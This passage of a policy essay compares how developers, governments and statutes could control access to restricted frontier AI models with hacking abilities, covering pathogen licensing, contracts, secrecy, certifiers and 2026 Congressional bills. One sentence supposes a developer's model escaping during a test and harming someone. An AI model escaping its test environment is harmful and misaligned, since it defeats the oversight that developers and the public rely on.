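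The Chinese rules mainly govern content and leave the selection of users to providers. They require providers to sign a service agreement with registered users. A provider that finds someone using the service illegally must take steps such as a warning, suspension or termination, and report the matter. But the rules do not apply to research or internal use if the public in mainland China has no access. A hacking model offered only to a few approved companies might therefore fall outside them, even though it could be more dangerous than a public chatbot.

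### How the United States licenses work with pathogens

American law on dangerous pathogens is an example of a statute that decides access person by person. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress required the government to keep a list of "select agents", such as the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. An organisation that wants to hold one must register, accept inspections and get authorisation for each transfer to another laboratory.

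Every scientist who will have access also needs approval. The FBI checks whether the applicant falls into any of the categories listed in the statute, which include people convicted of serious crimes, fugitives and citizens of countries the United States designates as sponsors of terrorism. Approval lasts up to three years. Scientists who work with the most dangerous agents undergo further suitability checks. Holding an agent without registration is a crime, so a laboratory cannot avoid the system by finding a less cautious supplier.

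A rejected applicant can ask for a review and then go to court. The government may show sensitive evidence to the reviewer without showing it to the applicant if disclosure could compromise national security or a police investigation. This seriously disadvantages the applicant, but it lets someone who wasn't involved in the original decision read the secret evidence.

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias et al., 2010) estimates that research on these agents became two to five times as expensive, measured by papers published per dollar of funding. The rules may explain only part of the change, because funding also surged in those years and money spent on new laboratories takes time to produce papers. The rules also did not prevent every accident. In 2015 the US Army discovered that its Dugway laboratory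 had been sending out live anthrax for years in shipments it believed were harmless.

Pathogens are easier to license than AI models in several ways. Fewer than 250 registered organisations hold them, and a scientist has to be in the room to use them. A restricted model might have many thousands of users in different countries, and it can answer a harmless question and a dangerous one within a minute. Developers have one advantage over pathogen regulators, because they can watch what approved users do and cut them off at once.

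### A refused application

Suppose a five-person company in Porto maintains software that hospitals in several countries use to schedule operations. It applies for access to a restricted model to search its own code for flaws, and is refused. The table compares its position under Anthropic's programme, the US federal framework and a hypothetical American licensing statute. The hypothetical statute copies the review procedure for pathogens and accepts foreign applicants.

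| | Developer's programme | Federal framework | Licensing statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who draws up the tiers? | The developer, with US officials involved in the highest tier | US officials, who set a classified threshold and choose partners with the developer | The legislature, with details set by an agency |
| Can the company read the criteria? | Mostly, but not how the developer weighs them | No | Yes, except for classified parts |
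| What can it do about a refusal? | Reapply after seven days; no appeal mentioned | No known procedure, and no rights under the order | Ask for a review, then go to court |
| Who is told? | The company; the developer need not tell anyone else | Unknown; the company might never learn that anyone had considered it | The company and the agency, and a court if it appeals |

The company is worst off under the federal framework, though the comparison is slightly unfair because the framework was designed for the weeks before a model's wider release. The framework has no known application form, but once the developer opens its own programme, the company can apply there like anyone else.

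The choice between the developer's programme and the statute is less obvious. Anthropic aims to decide applications for its lowest tier in two days, so a company that forgot to attach a document could reapply and have access within a fortnight. A statutory review might take months, while hospitals kept running the flawed software. But if Anthropic refused the company because of its nationality or a mistaken suspicion, reapplying would achieve nothing, and only the statute would let someone outside Anthropic correct the decision.

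The imaginary statute also gives the company in Porto more rights than real export law would. Under export law, the exporter applies for the licence, so Anthropic would receive the reasons for the decision and choose whether to appeal. The company would not be a party, even though the decision was about it. Congress would have to give foreign applicants these rights deliberately, and they have no vote in US elections to press for them.

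Even a licence would not guarantee access. It permits a developer to supply someone but does not normally require the developer to do so, just as a laboratory can decline to send anthrax to an approved scientist. The company could win its appeal, and Anthropic could still refuse to supply it on commercial grounds. To prevent this, a legislature would have to require developers to serve every licensed applicant on fair terms, as some telephone and electricity companies must. Developers would reasonably object to having to supply a dangerous model to a customer they distrusted.

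European law does not fill this gap. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints only from businesses that build AI systems on a model, and only about breaches of the developer's duties, such as those on documentation, copyright and safety. The Porto company wants to use the model to scan its code and has not built a system on it, and Anthropic would not breach any of these duties by refusing it access.

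Anthropic has offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If the terms allowed it, ENISA could use the model to check important software for companies that cannot get access themselves.

### Why contracts do so much of the work

Contracts can keep up with the technology. Between April and October 2026, Anthropic moved from giving access to a hand-picked group of partners to running a programme with published tiers. By contrast, New York's RAISE Act will take effect more than a year after the governor signed it, and by then developers will have replaced the models legislators had in mind.

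A contract can also be more specific than a statute. Anthropic, for example, has a rule about how often customers must replace their access keys, which would be odd in a statute. A developer can try such a rule on one group of customers and drop it if it fails. The developer can also use the same contract in Porto and Ohio, while two legislatures might take years to agree on a common standard, or might never agree.

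Revocable access also helps with safety, because a developer that sees signs of an attack can suspend the account immediately, without first proving anything to a judge. The developer also knows its own filters and logs better than an agency does. And because developers compete, a customer that dislikes one company's terms can sometimes find better ones elsewhere.

Contracts bind only the companies that choose to sign them. No contract obliges a developer to vet anyone, and a cautious developer may lose business to a careless one. When the AI Office found that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered too little information, it could require more under threat of a fine, whereas a private evaluator could only have complained or withdrawn.

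Statutes can also protect people who have no bargaining power because they are not customers. Patients at a hospital with unpatched software will never negotiate with Anthropic, but a legislature can consider their interests. It can also apply the same rule to every developer, so that caution no longer puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. A statutory duty continues when management changes, whereas a new chief executive may end a voluntary programme because it is too expensive.

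Statutes and contracts differ less in some ways than is usually claimed. Governments can act very quickly under a statute, as Anthropic experienced on a Friday evening in June. They can also keep information secret under one, as export law, Article 78 and the pathogen rules show. Some contract terms are public, because developers publish their standard terms. Legislation also often works through private documents. SB 53 requires developers to follow frameworks they wrote themselves, and China requires a service agreement.

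The argument that statutes change too slowly is stronger for some rules than for others. A login requirement may need to change within a month of a new kind of attack. But an applicant's interest in knowing why a developer refused it access does not change when a new model comes out, so a statute is probably not too slow to protect that interest.

### The costs and constitutional limits of licensing

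Compulsory licensing would delay defenders as well as criminals, and some criminals would avoid the delay by using models whose weights are already online. Large companies can pay specialists to handle an application, while a volunteer who maintains a small program may give up. Regulators need specialists too. In spring 2026, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and licensing thousands of users would require a much larger agency. Licensing would also let the government withhold licences from people it dislikes, a danger that critics already see in the informal American system.

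In the United States, licensing would face constitutional challenges. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine a licensing system in which developers need approval before they train a model, release its weights or sell access to it. They think Congress would have to pass a new law to authorise this system, because courts are unwilling to find such important powers in old statutes. They also worry that normal rule-making, with its notices and public comments, would be too slow for AI.

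The First Amendment is a harder obstacle to assess. Courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", a rule that requires permission before someone speaks or publishes. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text that people use it to write, but not its weights. The closest precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wrote an encryption program in the 1990s and needed a government licence to publish it. A trial court agreed that source code was speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel ruled for Bernstein. The appeals court then withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The precedent is therefore not binding, and later courts have given software less protection the more it works as a tool.

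Mark and Scher conclude that Congress could probably require approval for releasing a model, even if the First Amendment applies. The Supreme Court has allowed some licensing of speech, such as the review of films by former state boards, where officials had to decide quickly and a court could promptly review a refusal. An AI law with a strict deadline and a right of appeal would be more likely to be upheld than one that gave officials open-ended discretion. Their conclusion may be optimistic, since both work for organisations concerned with AI risk, and Scher's, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence. They are more cautious about classifying AI research, which they say the government could justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

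A law that required users to have a licence to ask a chatbot about politics would almost certainly fail in court. A licence requirement for a tool that writes working attacks on computers would be easier to defend, because it would restrict what the tool does more than what the user wants to express. The government would also have to give licence holders notice and some kind of hearing before revoking their licences, although in an emergency the hearing could come afterwards.

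These protections would do little for the company in Porto. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Any right to challenge an American refusal would have to come from the licensing statute.

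## When secrecy is justified, and how confidential agreements can be made accountable

A right of appeal would do little for the company in Porto if the developer or the government could keep the reasons for the refusal secret. Some reasons do have to stay secret, but it helps to consider each part of an access arrangement separately, because a good reason for hiding one part often doesn't justify hiding another. The parties might want to hide the arrangement's existence, its admission criteria, its terms, the names of those involved, decisions on individual applicants, or technical findings.

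### What to keep secret, and for how long

Hiding an arrangement's existence does the most damage, because people cannot question something they have never heard of. OpenAI's old exit agreements, for example, barred former employees from mentioning them, so colleagues still at the company could not learn what they would have to sign. Publicity has risks too. Outsiders began using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, but they got in through a contractor's system, and better security there would have protected the model more reliably than silence. Hiding a contract's existence may be justified for a covert intelligence operation, since news of the contract could expose the operation, but cleared legislators can still know about it.

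Developers may worry that applicants will tailor their applications to published criteria. How much this matters depends on how easy the criteria are to fake. Anthropic accepts credit for discovering a published flaw as evidence that a testing firm is genuine, and knowing this does not help an impostor who has never found one. But a fraudster who knew which signals make a developer suspect a false identity could avoid them. A developer can therefore publish what applicants must prove and keep secret how it detects lies. If it also hides the criteria, honest applicants waste time, and outsiders cannot see whether a rule excludes a whole country.

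The more a contract term affects people who never signed the contract, the stronger the case for publishing it. Many terms, such as prices and filter designs, matter mainly to the parties and their competitors. But the Pentagon's promises about surveillance and the conditions under which OpenAI could cut off Cursor's users also affect outsiders.

Users may want anonymity because they fear becoming targets, as some Glasswing participants did. But without names, a security company cannot tell whether a competitor has access to a model that the company was denied, and voters cannot tell whether officials favoured their friends. A developer could name large companies and public bodies, which are obvious targets anyway, and give only totals for everyone else. Those totals have to cover broad categories, because a figure for "hospitals in Malta" might identify a single hospital.

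Decisions on individual applicants should rarely be public, since they may reveal that an applicant has weak security or is suspected of a crime. Applicants have a much stronger claim than the public to know the reasons for a decision. For example, if a developer confuses an applicant with someone on a sanctions list, the applicant cannot correct the mistake without learning of it. If the evidence came from an informant, an independent reviewer can read it instead of the applicant, as American law on pathogens allows.

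Secrecy is usually easiest to justify for technical findings, but often only for a limited time. An unpatched flaw needs to stay secret only until users have installed the fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days before it publishes the details. Test questions are useless once developers can train on them, but an agency could publish old questions after replacing them. Trade secrets can stay valuable for years, but an evaluator can often state its conclusions without revealing the secrets. Customers cannot judge a model properly while findings about it are secret, so a secrecy clause should specify the date or event that ends the secrecy.

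### Five questions for the federal framework

Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, draws a similar line for the government's unpublished framework. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable. De Mooy would let officials classify particular technical findings, but not the fact that a review took place, how long it lasted or how it ended. A developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer five questions:

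1. What makes a model subject to review?
2. How long can the review last, and what happens when time runs out?
3. Who decides who gets access, and by what criteria?
4. What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?
5. What will the public learn, and when?

The executive order only partly answers the first two questions. On the third, De Mooy says that roughly 100 organisations had access in August under unpublished criteria.

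For the first question, De Mooy takes the export rules for encryption as a model. The United States has long controlled exports of encryption products partly by the length of the key, the secret number that locks and unlocks a message. For symmetric encryption, where both sides use the same key, the threshold is 56 bits. A manufacturer can tell from the key length whether the rules apply, while the government's methods of assessment stay classified. For AI, officials would publish the abilities that trigger a review and keep the tests secret.

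The main objection is that hacking ability has no simple measure like bit length. A developer has to test a model to learn how well it hacks, and the answer depends on the test. In reply, De Mooy proposes using a public threshold only as a first screen. The computing power used in training is easy to measure, but further training can make a model more dangerous without moving it past the threshold. Officials would therefore also consider further training, how the developer plans to release the model and how widely people will use it. With a broad screen, reviewers would spend time on some harmless models, but developers could predict whether they needed a review.

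De Mooy would also set a maximum length for reviews, after which the developer could release the model by default. A review could end in approval, approval with conditions, a limited release, a fixed delay to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named legal power. In June, OpenAI waited about two weeks to release GPT-5.6 widely, with no published deadline for the government's decision.

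With default release, an overworked agency could miss the deadline and allow a dangerous model to be released, or a developer could withhold data until the deadline passed. Starting the review period only when the developer has submitted everything would solve the second problem. The first is harder to solve because officials would have to name a legal power to restrict the model after the deadline, and the doubtful basis of the June directive to Anthropic suggests that they may lack a suitable one. The order's 30 days also end with release to other trusted partners, so the rule would need a second deadline for release to everyone else.

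A developer that disagreed with a decision would get a written explanation, with narrow redactions for national security, and could appeal to another government authority. This would help correct mistakes and expose political favours, though it would take staff time and create some risk of leaks. An organisation that officials leave off the list of trusted partners also needs an explanation, and one sentence naming the criterion it failed would take little effort.

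### Checking what the public cannot see

Publishing annual statistics is among the easiest remedies. De Mooy wants the government to report how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Readers could tell from the figures that reviews were getting slower, but not whether a particular decision was right. Because there are so few frontier developers, they might also guess which company a figure described.

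Someone with a security clearance therefore has to examine individual decisions. This could be a congressional committee or an inspector general, an official who audits a federal agency from within. De Mooy suggests that an agency that fails to publish its statistics should have to notify the committee or the inspector general, and that repeated failures should send the framework back to Congress for renewal. Cleared readers can find a favour hidden in a classified file, but they may be unable to tell the public about it. They may also lack independence. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, and a federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. Reporting to members of both parties in Congress would provide some protection against this.

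Contracts need a different procedure because sensitive and harmless clauses often appear on the same page. The parties could black out passages, give a reason and an expiry date for each, and send the full text to an official who can overrule them. OpenAI and the Pentagon would then have to explain why the entire "System Oversight" section of their contract must be secret, including any sentence about who can switch off a filter. This rule might encourage parties to write vaguer clauses or settle delicate points by phone, so it should cover side letters and require the parties to put any limits on use in writing.

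### Responsible Access Policies

Developers could adopt some of these procedures without waiting for legislation. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) sets out what a Responsible Access Policy should contain. The developer first tests what a model can do under each style of access, such as chat, fine-tuning or downloadable weights. It then assesses the risks that different groups of users pose, given their skill, time and resources. Finally, it commits in advance to conditions for granting and revoking each group's access.

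An Access Assessment Matrix helps make these decisions easier to follow by setting out types of access against groups of users. For example, a developer considering whether to offer fine-tuning would assess a government institute, a university laboratory and the public separately. It might find that even unskilled users could remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, and so offer fine-tuning only to the institute. It would also state what would change its decision, such as a new safeguard that still worked after fine-tuning in tests.

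Kembery and Reed call a decision to widen access "roll-forward" and a decision to narrow it "roll-back". Under their proposal, the developer would specify for both its tests, what counts as a significant result, how it will consider the people affected and who is accountable. It would keep a detailed policy internally, publish a summary and write a short memo for governments. Anthropic's programme for Mythos already has published tiers and requirements for evidence, but Anthropic decides at its "sole discretion" when a breach justifies withdrawing access. A roll-back commitment would make such decisions more predictable.

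The main weakness is that a company would write and apply its own rules, sometimes against its commercial interests. Kembery and Reed warn that a poorly implemented policy could reduce support for legislation without making access safer. The best reply is that California could enforce some of these rules. Kembery and Reed recommend including the policy in a developer's safety framework, and under the state's SB 53, passed after they wrote, the attorney general could sue a large developer for breaking a promise made there, at least if it concerned catastrophic risk. The risk of being sued also gives developers a reason to promise less.

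### Private certifiers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025), who later advised the White House, proposed rewarding developers for accepting outside supervision. A government commission would license several private certifiers that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry. A developer could choose one, meet its published safety and security standards, and undergo an annual audit. In return, people harmed by a user's misuse of a model could not sue the developer in tort, the branch of law that covers negligence and similar wrongs.

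If an approved user of a restricted model used it to attack a hospital, the hospital could sue the attacker. It could sue a certified developer only if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball compares developers with telephone companies, which fraud victims cannot sue just because the fraudster used a phone, and worries that one bad ruling by a judge or jury with no expertise in AI could disrupt the whole industry. A developer would remain liable if its own model escaped during a test and harmed someone. Legislators could exclude the largest disasters from the protection, or let victims overcome it by proving that the developer had not taken reasonable care.

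The plan does not specifically address who gets access, but a certifier could check whether a developer applied its admission rules consistently. The certifier would have more influence than METR has now because it could take away the developer's legal protection.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), presents the main objection to relying on private certifiers, which is that the market for them does not yet exist. The government therefore has to do the checking at first, and it must always be able to act if private checks fail. In the plan set out in ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the government would examine developers, receive confidential filings and publish an annual report of combined results. It would eventually assign a verifier to each area of risk.

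Ball could reply that a government agency would struggle to hire the same scarce specialists, and that competing certifiers could find better methods. But developers might also choose the most lenient certifier. Ball answers that the commission could revoke that certifier's licence, which would remove legal protection from all its clients and so give developers a reason to avoid careless certifiers. The threat may be too severe to be credible, though, since the commission might hesitate to expose several leading developers to lawsuits because of one client's failure. ARI's point about government authority is harder to answer, because Ball's commission could investigate developers, but the government would need a separate law to give it the power to stop a dangerous model.

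### Bills in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it would require frontier developers to report to the government and undergo outside audits. It would also protect whistleblowers and override some state AI laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal proposal so far for frontier AI safety, but thought it would be harmful overall because it would override so many state laws.

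On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill developed from the same project, according to Obernolte's office. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. If the release is confidential for security reasons, the developer could delay publication but would have to send the report to the Commerce Department by the time the release begins. A regulator would therefore know about a future project like Glasswing from the start. But the delay has no time limit, so the public might never see a report on a model that only confidential partners used.

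Developers could redact their reports, but would have to justify the redactions and send the department the full text. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier, which would send its assessments to the department and the company at the same time. Federal or state attorneys general could ask the department to review redactions in the published versions, but the public could not. Unlike Ball's plan, the bill makes verification compulsory and protects verifiers, but not developers, from most lawsuits. It gives the largest developers at least a year to comply after the first suitable verifier gets a licence, which partly addresses ARI's concern about the missing market for verifiers.

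The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The secretary would have to state its basis, explain any failure to warn the developer first and inform Congress within three days. A developer could request a hearing, at which the department would have to show its evidence and justify the order. The secretary would have to support a final order with written findings, and it would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it based on new findings. The department would publish final orders, with redactions, and courts could review them.

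These rules would have had a limited effect on the government's action against Anthropic in June. The restrictions lasted less than three weeks, so they could have begun and ended under a provisional order. The department would not have had to publish that order while it was in force, and a court could have heard only constitutional challenges to it. But Anthropic would have received a written explanation, and Congress would have learned of the order within days.

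The bill would make its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could try to avoid the procedure by citing a different reason, such as espionage. They could also ask a developer to delay a model, as they asked OpenAI. The bill might allow OpenAI to sue over such a request, but a company that has agreed to cooperate is unlikely to sue. Customers and rejected applicants would get no hearing, even though an order could restrict particular groups of users. The bill would not require developers to explain why they refuse someone access.

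The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill's limits on state legislation are aimed at laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. States would lose much of their power to set stricter rules on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reports, although state attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules.

Other proposals cover parts of the problem. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents, according to De Mooy. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to submit advanced systems to a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) records that the bill was introduced in the Senate in September 2025 and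 referred to committee. The Center for American Progress describes the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address the issue. The Center wants disclosure and court review whenever an administration restricts a model, and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the restriction.

None of these bills appears to have become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committees but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). That week, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described legislators as divided and Trump as opposed to regulation. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any unfinished bills in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers (*What the Blue Wave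 Means for AI Policy*, 2026). Trump could still veto any bills Congress passes.

### A one-page public notice

A developer could publish a useful notice about its vetted-access programme without waiting for Congress. The example below uses an imaginary developer and invented figures.

| Subject | Text of the notice |
|---|---|
| Purpose | We give approved defenders a restricted model to find and fix software flaws. |
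| Who decides | Our access team decides. A government agency also reviews applications to test power grids. |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals who defend software or networks, in the countries listed on our website. |
| What you must show | Your identity, your security work, a secure account and permission to test the systems you name. |
| Timing | We decide within 10 working days or tell you why we need longer. |
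| Refusal or withdrawal | We tell you which requirement you did not meet. You can appeal to someone who did not make the decision and who can see all the evidence. We reply within 15 working days. |
| Your duties | Test only with permission. Report flaws to the software's maker. You may privately warn others at risk. |
| Your data | We store prompts for 30 days. Approved staff may read them after a safety alert. |
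| Last six months | 1,240 applications: 860 approved, 290 refused, 90 pending. 61 appeals, 14 successful. |
| Grounds for refusal | Evidence of work 150, identity 70, account security 40, legal restrictions 20, risk of misuse 10. |
| What we withhold | Users' names, detection methods and unpatched flaws. An outside reviewer checks a sample of our decisions every year. |
| Next update | In six months, or sooner if the rules change. |

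An attacker would learn little from this notice, because it does not describe the filters, give the model's web address or identify the contractors who can reach it. An impostor would learn that the developer wants evidence of security work, but would still have to fabricate that evidence and get it past detection methods that the notice does not reveal.

The company in Porto would know which requirement it had failed to meet and how to appeal. It could send more evidence if it had sent too little, but if the developer had cited a legal restriction, the company would know that another certificate would not help. "Risk of misuse" is a vaguer ground, and a developer could use it to hide an arbitrary refusal. Publishing the number of refusals on each ground makes this easier to spot, because readers could see a jump from ten to 100 and ask the developer to explain it.

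The 61 appeals would be about ten a month, which a small team could handle. A developer with many more applicants would need more reviewers, and might reasonably ask for new evidence before accepting a second appeal. The outside reviewer would also cost money, but without one, readers would have to trust the developer's own figures. If the figures were false, the US Federal Trade Commission could act, because it has power over companies that deceive their customers.
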